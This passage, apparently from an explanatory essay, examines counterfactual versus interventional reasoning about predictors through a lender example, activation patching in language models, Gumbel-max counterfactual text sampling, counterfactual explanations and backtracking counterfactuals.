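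The reruns also reveal the coupling. Overwriting the field with a 1 for everyone leaves the approval rate at 45%. From the approval rates alone, an analyst could not tell whether every decision stayed the same or equal numbers of applicants gained and lost approval. Running each case twice shows that no decision changes, because people without savings stay below the 0.5 threshold and people with savings stay above it.

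Hidden common causes of the inputs are not an obstacle either. They can affect the output only through the inputs, so nobody has to measure them. Janzing and colleagues show this with three inputs that share a hidden cause. In the population where family circumstances helped people both to find work and to save, a 1 in the employment field still adds exactly 0.10 to a score.

### What a physical experiment can sample

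People are harder to study because what has been observed about a person can contradict the action to be tested. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the example of people who died after a treatment. No experiment can show what share of them would have lived without it, since the experimenter would have to both give the treatment to and withhold it from the same person.

Experimenters can nevertheless use physical operations to sample from some counterfactual distributions. Raghavan and Bareinboim, whose work *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises, call these distributions "realizable". Besides ordinary randomisation, they allow the experimenter to change the value that a variable passes to some of the mechanisms it feeds, while the others still receive the original value.

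Employment feeds two mechanisms, one that produces savings and one that computes the score. Overwriting the employment field sends a 1 to the predictor, but the applicant's savings still reflect being unemployed. The resulting score depends on two different values of employment at once, which puts it on the counterfactual level of Pearl's ladder, yet anyone with access to the form can observe it.

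We still can't observe the same person's savings both with and without a job, because the savings mechanism runs only once per life. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm to sort possible sources of information into trials that someone could run and assumptions that no trial can replace. The probability that treatment would turn a given person's good outcome into a bad one is in the second group. In the lender example, this is d, the share of people who save only without a job.

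This restriction does not apply to a network, because an analyst can run any part of it twice on the same case and observe both members of the pair.

### Patching activations

Researchers use reruns to study the inside of a network as well as its inputs. Their standard method is activation patching, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains with an example about grammar. A language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To test whether some component of the model carries the information about number, a researcher does the following:

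1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again with the recorded activation in place of the component's own, and let the later layers recompute.

The component's indirect effect is the change in the preference from step 2 to step 3. For one prompt, this is a counterfactual comparison, because the words, the weights and everything upstream of the component are the same in both runs. The mean of these changes over a sample of prompts is an average interventional effect.

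The researcher's choice of patch determines which effect the mean measures. If each prompt receives an activation from its own partner, as "The manager" does from "The managers", the mean is the effect of a policy that treats prompts differently, such as reversing each applicant's employment status. Patching the same activation a into every prompt gives E[Ŷ|do(a)]. A common choice is the component's average activation, but the network may never produce that value. Mueller cites two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, so rerunning the model with that average gives the exact effect of a state that never occurs.

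Mueller considers counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, were more cautious in February 2026. They hold that patching supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention remain largely unverifiable.

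In their example of a model that refuses harmful requests, a change in the refusal rate shows that intervening on the activations affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). If a researcher finds a change that would have made the model refuse one such prompt, the finding applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts would require a structural model.

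Another of their examples uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". In their account, patching performs the action step of the three-step procedure but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. A researcher would first have to infer what else in the model's internal state, besides the recorded activations, had led to "Paris".

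### What the disagreement is about

Joshi and colleagues would have the weaker case if the dispute were only about the network. When the output is the probability of "Paris", the prompt and the weights fully determine it, so there is no further internal state to infer. The network's code is the structural model, and once someone runs the patched prompt, the intervention has been observed. Joshi and colleagues themselves count patching on a specific prompt as counterfactual evidence in their coding rules, and they list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as open.

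They also took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the level of Pearl's ladder that each claim's wording implied with the level its method could support. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrasing.

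Seven language models classified every claim, and they agreed only moderately about the level that the wording implied (Krippendorff's α was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

The coding rules place words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual level. A team that patches a layer, sees a change and writes that the layer "encodes" sentiment is therefore counted as making a claim one level above its evidence. This is a fair warning about claims of meaning and uniqueness, but it is not evidence that anyone is wrong about what a particular patched prompt produces. Joshi and colleagues themselves say the figure does not mean the underlying findings are unreliable.

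The meaning of internal variables is a more serious source of disagreement. Researchers often re-describe a network's activations as a smaller or sparser set of variables and name them. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the variables only have to reconstruct the activations, any reversible remixing of them works equally well. One solution may have separate variables for speech and music, while another blends the two. The question "What if the speech variable had been zero?" then has different answers under different descriptions, even though each answer comes from an exact rerun.

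Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how such a claim can become impossible to refute. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A's distribution. Omar takes an action that makes B equal 5, but A's distribution changes. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A's distribution stays the same, her prediction can't fail, even if B causes A. Jørgensen et al. prove that, under this reading, every causal Bayesian network that fits the observational data counts as correct about interventions.

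The same could happen with a network. Suppose a researcher adds a vector labelled "honesty" to the activations, and the model's answers become more formal as well as more honest. Perhaps honesty leads to formality in this model, or perhaps the vector contains both. Reruns show precisely what the vector does, but they can't show which description is right unless the researcher has said beforehand what would count as changing honesty alone. Jørgensen and colleagues describe several ways to define interventions that avoid the circularity, but each gives up some intuitive property.

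People can also disagree about what to hold fixed. Suppose that removing a component directly lowers the model's score for the right answer by 2 points, and that a later component responds by adding back 1.5. The score falls by 0.5 if the later component can respond, and by 2 if the researcher freezes it at its original activation. Both numbers are exact, and they differ for the same reason that employment adds 0.10 to the average score with savings frozen and 0.25 with savings free to respond. Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays the same. In a network, a researcher can do this by choosing which parts to freeze.

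### Causes that a single change misses

It can be hard to say which parts of a network caused an output, even with perfect access to counterfactuals. One problem is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by a simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it.

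Mueller describes a network in which two neurons raise the activation of a third, which levels off once either is active. Suppose the third neuron's activation is the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the activations of the first two neurons and both equal 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the third neuron at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time will measure two effects of zero and may conclude that neither neuron matters. Averaging over similar prompts does not help, because the effects on those prompts are also zero.

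Averaging over more varied prompts might reveal effects that components hide from each other. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both help the model predict the names of countries. Each neuron hides the other's effect on questions that contain both sorts of terms, but removing the relevant neuron makes a difference on questions that contain only one sort. Mueller therefore recommends using diverse data and switching components on where they are normally off, as well as off where they are normally on. Testing every combination is infeasible in a large network, since n components have 2ⁿ subsets.

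A related problem is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Researchers have found "backup heads" in language models, components that take over when others are removed. According to Mueller, removing components one at a time would reveal the main component but not its backup, which has an effect only once the main one is removed. If the backup compensated completely, this method would reveal neither.

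Researchers have documented preemption in large language models, but Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in them. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable.

Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. Suppose a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. The hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so their survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, one component in a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though changing the first leaves the output the same.

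Mueller found a practical consequence in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had kept only components that affected the model's final answer. It included a component in layer 3 that recognises sequences, but nothing that explained how this component did so. When Mueller measured effects on the component itself, he found a chain of features in which early ones detected individual numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing lists.

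Each rerun still gives the correct result of a specified change, and the average of the reruns is the correct average for that change. But explaining what produced an output may require changing several components at once, or measuring effects on something other than the final output.

### When the output is sampled text

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible token (a word or part of a word), and a program called a sampler draws one at random. Reruns are deterministic if the output of interest is a probability. If it is the text, the sampler's random numbers are part of the noise, and a counterfactual has to reuse them. The model's probabilities alone don't determine what text those numbers would have produced for a different prompt, because that also depends on how the sampler turns them into tokens.

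One method is inverse-CDF sampling. The sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in a fixed order, and each segment's length is its token's probability. It then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains u.

Another method is Gumbel-max sampling. The sampler draws a separate random number G_t for each token t from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). It then picks the token with the largest value of

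log p(t) + G_t.

Both methods select each token with the right probability. With only two tokens, they also give the same counterfactuals. Suppose token A has probability p and token B has probability 1 − p. Gumbel-max picks A when

G_B − G_A < log(p/(1 − p)).

The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, so V = 1/(1 + exp(−(G_B − G_A))) is uniform between 0 and 1. The condition for picking A is then V < p, which is the inverse-CDF rule with V in place of u. Under both methods, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a draw that gave A gives A again, and a draw that gave B gives B again with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75%.

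With three tokens, the methods can disagree. Let the probabilities of A, B and C be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for one prompt, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for another. The table shows which token the same draw would give for the second prompt.

| Token drawn for the first prompt | How often | Second prompt, inverse-CDF (order A, B, C) | Second prompt, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 10%, C 40% |
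| B | 25% | C 100% | B 80%, C 20% |
| C | 25% | C 100% | C 100% |
| All draws | 100% | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% |

If the first prompt gave B, inverse-CDF sampling always gives C for the second, while Gumbel-max gives B again four times out of five. Listing B first reverses the inverse-CDF result, because B's segment is then the same for both prompts and a draw that gave B always gives B again. These differences disappear in the bottom row, as the averaging identity requires.

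Rerunning therefore removes the ambiguity only for someone who knows the sampler and its random numbers. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a Gumbel-max sampler into two language models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and saved the state of the random number generator at every token. Restarting from the same random seed is not enough if the new input has a different length, because the sampler would then use the same random numbers at different points in the text.

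Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max for its counterfactual stability, which means that the sampler switches from the original token to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the original. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it followed the original for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone.

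In a larger test, they had the models answer 2,000 questions. They then made two edited versions of each answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half, and regenerated the rest each time. Reusing the random numbers gave text closer to the original than fresh sampling did, for both models at every sampler setting they tried.

They also had the models invent census records and then changed each person's sex or race. In the 114 records from Llama, men and women had the same median income. When the researchers reused the random numbers, changing a man to a woman usually left his income the same or lowered it, and changing a woman to a man usually left hers the same or raised it. These individual comparisons showed an effect that the medians did not. To estimate only the average effect, though, the researchers could have used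 fresh random numbers.

Often nobody saved the random numbers used to generate an existing text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, handle this case by abduction. For each token in the text, they draw Gumbel numbers conditioned on that token winning, then reuse those numbers in a modified model. They acknowledge that other samplers would fit the same probabilities, and defend their choice mainly on the grounds that psychologists and economists have long modelled human choices in a similar way. The original texts in their experiments came from ordinary random sampling, so the results describe what a Gumbel-max sampler would have done.

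They used the method to look for side effects of changing a model. One technique, MEMIT, edits the weights to alter a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Others steer the activations towards honesty or a different gender, or train the model to follow instructions. For each modified model, they had the original model continue 500 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactual versions. A perfectly targeted change would have left the continuations almost the same. MEMIT came closest, changing 10–15% of the text as measured by edit distance. In one counterfactual for instruction training, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

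They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, the edited model placed it in Rome 54.6% of the time and in Paris 45.4%. Keeping only sentences that said "Paris" selects cases by their outcome, so these percentages can depend on the coupling and should not be read as the edit's overall success rate.

The choice of Gumbel-max probably favours Paris. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred. In the table, the second prompt gives B with a probability of 25%, but this rises to 80% if the first prompt gave B. A different sampler could therefore give a different figure for the same two models, unless the original model almost always answered these prompts with "Paris".

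For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the assumed sampler is the real one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text. We can judge the method by whether its texts are useful. But a claim about what a deployed model would have written must be based on the sampler the model actually used.

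### Changes outside the model

Every rerun starts from an input or activation that somebody has chosen. If the lender changes only the rejected applicant's employment field, his score is exactly 0.3. But if he had really had a job, he might also have had savings, and his score would have been either 0.3 or 0.8. Rerunning the predictor gives the right score for each version of him but can't show which version would have existed, because that depends on how he would have responded to having a job.

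Tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems give a similar example. A bank tells Kate that she would have got a loan if she had earned €5,000 more, but its calculation leaves her savings at €6,000.

The word "interventional" can obscure this limit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports that researchers had come to use it for Shapley values that explain only the algorithm and ignore causal relations among the features in the world. The paper reserves "causal" for values that try to include those relations. A regulator who asks for the "interventional" effect of employment may therefore receive the 0.10 instead of the 0.25.

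When a model takes text or images, the concept of interest is usually not a separate input that someone can change. Suppose a model predicts a restaurant's rating from a customer's review, and someone asks what it would have predicted if the food had been better. To answer by rerunning the model, they need the review the customer would have written after a better meal.

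## The case that counterfactual explanations answer a different question

In every method so far, an analyst chooses a change and observes the predictor's output. With most tools for "counterfactual explanation", the user instead chooses an output, and the tool searches for a small change to the input that produces it. If the two approaches answer different questions, a regulator could collect a correct explanation for every applicant and still not learn how a steady job affects the average score.

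### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if his income had been £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing to know how the model works inside.

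Let x be a person's input and y′ the output that the person would like. The method looks for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises an output that is far from the target, and d measures how far the new input is from the old one. In practice, one solves for x′ with a given weight λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The predictor f and all the inputs that the explanation does not change stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues point out that their approach therefore needs no knowledge of how the inputs affect each other in the world.

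They suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in an input that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

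The choice of distance greatly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above average. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest change lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. When they rescaled the inputs to allow for their different spreads, it lowered the grade-point average to 3.0 and the exam score to 34. For another student, ordinary squared distance gave an impossible grade-point average of −1.6.

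Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, compare this use of "counterfactual" with the one in causal inference. They define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" part, such as a treatment, and want to know the "then" part. Researchers who build counterfactual explanations do the reverse, choosing a "then" part, such as an approved loan, and looking for the "if" part. The table lists some other differences they describe.

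| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate a causal effect | Explain a prediction |
| Quantity of interest | Difference in outcomes | Changes to the inputs |
| Usual level | A sample | One case |
| Type of relationship | Causal | Correlation |
| Assumptions | About how the data arise | About the given predictor |

### Why no explanation mentions a job

When applicants are approved at a score of 0.5 or more, changing only the savings field always reverses the decision, and changing only the employment field never does. The smallest change that reverses the decision is therefore to gain savings for every rejected applicant and to lose them for every approved one, so employment doesn't appear in any of the explanations.

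Yet the approval rate would be 30% if nobody had a job and 60% if everyone did. The explanations miss this effect because employment affects approval only through savings, and the search treats employment and savings as separate fields.

One could still average the outputs. If each rejected applicant received the nearest change, all of them would be approved, but only because the search chose approval as its target. Those without a job would score 0.7 and those with one 0.8, so their average score would be

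(0.35 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.8) / 0.55 = 0.736.

This describes an intervention, but on the savings of rejected applicants rather than on everyone's employment. The averaging identity requires X to take the same value in every counterfactual, but the search sets X to whatever value helps reach the target.

How often employment appears in the explanations also depends on the threshold. If the lender raises it to 0.75 without changing the predictor, only applicants with both a job and savings are approved. Those with savings but no job need a job, and those with neither need both, so employment appears in the explanations for 71% of rejected applicants instead of none. A job still raises the average score by 0.25, but its effect on the approval rate doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points. Nobody could work out that doubling from the increase in how often employment appears.

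Wachter and colleagues warn that although an explanation that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the inputs. In the law school example, the explanations for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. They think large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual decisions.

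### Counting how often each input changes

A natural response is to generate several explanations per person and count how often they change each input. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, used these counts to measure importance. An input's score for one case is the fraction of the generated counterfactuals that change it, and its overall score is the average over many cases. They generated the counterfactuals either by running Wachter and colleagues' search repeatedly from random starting points or by using DiCE, which looks for a set of counterfactuals that differ from each other.

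In the lender example, such scores depend on how many counterfactuals the tool returns. Every rejected applicant has exactly two possible counterfactuals that lead to approval, savings with a job and savings without one. If the tool returns only the nearest, employment has an importance of 0. If it returns both, employment changes in one of them for every applicant and has an importance of 0.5, although the predictor and the population are the same. The score also doesn't reflect whether a change helps or hurts, since for applicants who already have a job, the change is to lose it.

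Mothilal and colleagues compared their scores with those from two standard attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, on 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictor's outputs near a case and uses its coefficients as importance scores, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. The methods largely agreed on a LendingClub dataset, where a loan grade assigned by the company dominated the predictions. On the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, the correlation between the DiCE scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The two inputs that DiCE changed most often in 98% of cases ranked 13th and 18th in LIME. DiCE and the repeated Wachter search also agreed less with each other than the Wachter search did with LIME and SHAP.

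Part of the disagreement comes from the questions themselves. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when

0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5.

For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, LIME and SHAP assign much more importance to x₁ because its coefficient is larger. But lowering either x₁ by 0.12 or x₂ by 0.51 is enough to change the output. If x₂ typically varied five times as much as x₁, the counterfactual that changes x₂ would be nearer under Wachter and colleagues' distance. A feature with a small effect can therefore appear in many counterfactual explanations if it can change by a large amount.

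They also used counterfactuals to test the attribution methods. To see whether a highly ranked input was necessary for a prediction, they let the search change only that input. On the German credit data, changing any one of the top three inputs produced fewer than half of the counterfactuals they requested, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the inputs outside the top three produced nearly all of them. To see whether a top input was sufficient, they held it fixed and let the search change the others. On two of the datasets, the search still found counterfactuals almost every time.

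These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they may seem. The test of necessity compared changing one input with changing 17, and a search that can change 17 inputs has many more ways to succeed. An input can also have the largest average effect without being able to reverse most decisions by itself. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) evaluates sets of inputs instead of single ones, which makes it possible to detect inputs that act in combination. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also found that many common methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient inputs. An importance score based on counterfactuals therefore gives the regulator a measure of how useful an input is for reversing decisions under a particular search, not an estimate of the effect of setting that input to a given value.

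### A model with separate answers to "How?" and "Why not?"

The counterfactual concept bottleneck models of Dominici and colleagues handle the two questions separately. To ask a "How?" question, a user sets one or more of the concepts from which the model predicts a class. To ask a "Why not?" question, the user names a different class, and the model generates a new set of concepts that should lead to that class.

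In the knee X-ray example, switching off bone spurs leaves the grade at 2. When the user asks why the grade is not 1, the model returns a version in which the joint space is no longer narrow but the bone spurs are still there. Someone who saw only this version would learn nothing about the effect of bone spurs, just as they would learn nothing about the effect of jobs from the lender's explanations.

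During training, the model receives an image with its correct concepts and class, together with a randomly chosen target class. The training objective rewards it for

- predicting the correct concepts and class;
- generating alternative concepts from which it predicts the target class;
- keeping its internal variables close to their prior distributions;
- keeping the internal variables behind the alternative concepts close to those behind the original ones.

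The last part serves the same purpose as Wachter and colleagues' distance by encouraging the model to change few concepts. Because the model learns in advance to generate alternatives, it doesn't have to search for each one. On a dataset of birds with 118 concepts, it took a few seconds, while methods that search step by step took up to a few hours.

Dominici and colleagues evaluated each question separately. For "What?", the new models predicted classes and concepts about as well as ordinary concept bottleneck models. For "How?", they measured how much predictions change on average when someone sets a concept. The test images showed simple shapes whose colour was strongly correlated with the class, although shape was what mattered. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, colour had an average effect of 0.17, about the same as each shape. In the new model, the effect of colour was 0.02,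 while the effects of the shapes rose from 0.13–0.16 to 0.18–0.32.

For "Why not?", the test was whether the generated concepts led the model to predict the requested class. They did so in 98.5% of cases on average across three datasets, compared with 94.3% for the best of four methods that add a counterfactual generator to an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

A high score on the "Why not?" test shows that the generator reaches its target. It doesn't estimate a concept's average effect, which Dominici and colleagues measured separately by setting concepts' values. Training the generator and the predictor together produced a different predictor that relied less on colour, so the results for colour don't show that generating counterfactuals reveals the effects in an existing predictor. The researchers suggest that the pressure to reverse a prediction with few changes made the model concentrate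 on the most decisive concepts.

Setting a concept in these models is like overwriting the employment field, because the other concepts keep their predicted values. The "How?" answers are therefore interventional, but they cover only the concept's direct effect.

### Keeping the causal laws and changing the noise

Using a causal model does not by itself turn a counterfactual into an answer about interventions. Backtracking counterfactuals use an SCM, but they keep all its equations and explain a hypothetical event by changing the noise. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with the equations

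X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := X + Y + U_Z,

where each noise term is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which implies noise values of 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

An ordinary structural counterfactual replaces the equation for Y and leaves X at 1, which gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. A backtracking counterfactual instead changes the noise values so that X + U_Y equals 3, and many combinations do this. Raising U_Y to 2 also gives Z = 3. Raising U_X to 2 raises X too, which gives Z = 4. Raising both by a half gives Z = 3.5. To choose between these options, the analyst specifies a "backtracking conditional", which states how likely each new noise setting is, given the original one. It usually favours settings close to the original.

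The average over all cases can now differ from the interventional mean. Suppose we treat changes to U_X and U_Y as equally likely and use the closest solution for each case. The new value of U_X is then

U_X + (3 − U_X − U_Y)/2,

which averages 1.5 because the original noise terms average 0. The average of Z is therefore 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Under do(Y=3), X would keep its average of 0 and Z would average 3. If only U_Y could change, the backtracking average would also be 3, and if only U_X could change, it would be 6. The averaging identity fails because it needs each case to keep its own noise.

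The figure of 4.5 is also the average of Z among cases where Y is 3. The lender example can also produce this kind of match. One option in the paper is to ignore what actually happened and draw the new noise from its ordinary distribution, given that the hypothetical event is true. In the population where family circumstances affect both jobs and savings, the average score "if he had had a job" would then be 0.715 instead of 0.60, and 0.715 is the average among people who have jobs.

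In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023), Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied the idea to images by training neural networks to represent the equations. Their method infers a case's noise, then looks for the closest noise that gives a chosen variable its new value. They tested it on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. When they asked for a brighter digit, the backtracking version was also thicker, but the interventional version was not. When they asked for a thicker digit, the two versions were identical, because thickness has no causes in the model apart from its own noise. For the same reason, the lender's backtracking average would be 0.60 if a coin flip assigned jobs and the method changed only the result of the flip.

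Kladny and colleagues also show that a nearest counterfactual explanation is a special case of backtracking. In a model with only two variables, an input X and the prediction Ŷ := f(X), we can ask what would have been different if the prediction had been "approve". Backtracking keeps f and looks for the closest input that would have led to approval, although it measures closeness in terms of the noise behind the input. An intervention on the prediction would instead replace f's output with "approve", as a bank manager might when overruling the model. The applicant's job and savings would stay the same, so he would learn nothing about what he needed to change.

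Even a complete set of backtracking counterfactuals would not determine the effects of interventions. Suppose a fair coin determines X. In one model, Y copies X, and in another, Y copies the coin. X and Y are always equal in both models, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* proves that models like these give the same answer to every backtracking question. But under do(X=1), the average of Y is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

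The paper recommends backtracking for diagnosis, not as a replacement for interventions. It cites psychology experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of a hypothetical event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects. A person who wonders what kind of applicant the lender would have approved may want a backtracking answer, but the regulator is asking about effects.

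### Treating the changes as interventions

Some philosophers object to separating explanations from interventions so sharply. Judea Pearl and James Woodward hold, roughly, that X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed. When a nearest counterfactual explanation changes only one input, that input meets this standard. Changing the savings field while leaving the employment field alone changes the lender's decision, so savings are a cause of that decision. If an explanation changes several inputs, one can treat them as a single variable and apply the same test.

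On this view, the word "correlation" in Shmueli and colleagues' comparison is misleading if it refers to the predictor. They themselves write that these explanations describe what causes the model to make a prediction. The word is fairer as a description of relationships in the world outside the model, such as the one between ice-cream sales and drownings.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, goes further and asks what an explanation would have to include to guide action. Beckers, who also co-wrote *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describes a lender that approves a loan when

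income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An unsuccessful applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, so his initial deposit was 2,500. If his savings stay fixed, he would need an income above 100,000 to succeed. If his savings respond to his income, an income above 85,000 is enough, because his savings would then exceed 28,000.

Beckers reads Wachter and colleagues' explanations as claims of the first kind, in which every other input stays fixed. These claims are correct about the model but guide action only if the person can keep those inputs fixed. The second kind, the usual counterfactual in causal theory, can also mislead, since an applicant who hears that 85,000 is enough might spend his savings and be refused again. Beckers therefore proposes that an explanation state which variables must stay at their present values and which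 the applicant must allow to respond without interference. If no input affects another, the readings always agree, but Beckers considers this rare.

If savings can change with employment, employment reappears in the lender's explanations. For people who would save only if they had a job, getting one would be enough to reverse a refusal. They make up 15% of all applicants and 27% of those rejected. Identifying them requires an SCM, though, and an analyst who uses one for this is setting employment to a chosen value and computing the decision, which is the procedure that the averaging identity covers.

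A list of explanations can also be incomplete, even under the causal reading. A search for the nearest change can miss any cause that needs a larger change, and a lender that wanted to hide its use of some input could choose a distance measure that treats changes to that input as very large. Offering several different explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

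An auditor can still use the explanations to decide which interventions to test. The lender's explanations all point to savings, so the auditor could rerun the model with every applicant's savings field set to 1, and then to 0. The average score would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and the approval rate from 100% to 0%. Those figures come from the reruns rather than the explanations. The auditor would have to think of testing employment without help from the explanations.

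## Whether errors in generated counterfactuals cancel in the average

If the lender's model read letters instead of a form, an auditor could no longer test the effect of employment by typing a 1 into a field. A person or a language model would have to write the letter each applicant would have sent if employed, and would get some things wrong. The average over many applicants can still be right if the mistakes cancel.

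### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average that these methods try to estimate. In their SCM, a set of concepts and a noise term determine an image I, and a classifier f computes its output from the image alone. The causal concept effect of a concept C is

CaCE = E[f(I)|do(C=1)] − E[f(I)|do(C=0)],

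which is the difference between two interventional means. Cars have no such effect on a classifier's bicycle score if editing them out of photographs leaves the score unchanged, even if most photographs of bicycles contain cars. The definition changes one concept and holds the others fixed, so in the lender example it corresponds to the effect of 0.10, not the 0.25 that includes savings.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined an individual version for texts. Let x be a restaurant review and u the situation behind it, such as who the customer was and how the evening went. The individual causal concept effect of changing C to c′ is

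ICaCE = E[f(X)|do(C=c′), U=u] − f(x).

The mean of these individual effects over all cases is the causal concept effect (by the averaging identity), as long as we reverse the sign for cases where the counterfactual removes the concept.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the lender's model reads letters but gives the same scores as before, so the average is 0.60 if everyone has a job and 0.35 if nobody does. A language model rewrites 10,000 letters both ways. The error for each letter is the score of the rewritten version minus the score of the letter the applicant would have written. The table shows how different errors change the averages (± marks one standard error).

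| Mistake in the rewritten letters | Average with a job | Average without a job | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 | 0.60 ± 0.002 | 0.35 ± 0.002 | 0.25 ± 0.003 |
| Better spelling in every letter, worth 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 80% of letters with a job mention savings, instead of 60% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

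Random errors cancel across letters, and using four times as many letters halves the error that remains. The better spelling is a systematic error, so adding letters doesn't reduce it. It makes both averages wrong, but the two sets of letters share it, so it cancels when we subtract one average from the other, and the estimated effect is right. The extra savings appear in only one set, so neither adding letters nor comparing the sets removes the error they cause.

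Errors cancel only if they affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose only people without jobs make spelling mistakes and the lender, to save effort, keeps each applicant's real letter when it already states the job status being tested. The spelling then improves only in letters rewritten to give a job to someone who has none. The average with a job becomes 0.625, the average without one stays at 0.35, and the estimated effect is 0.275.

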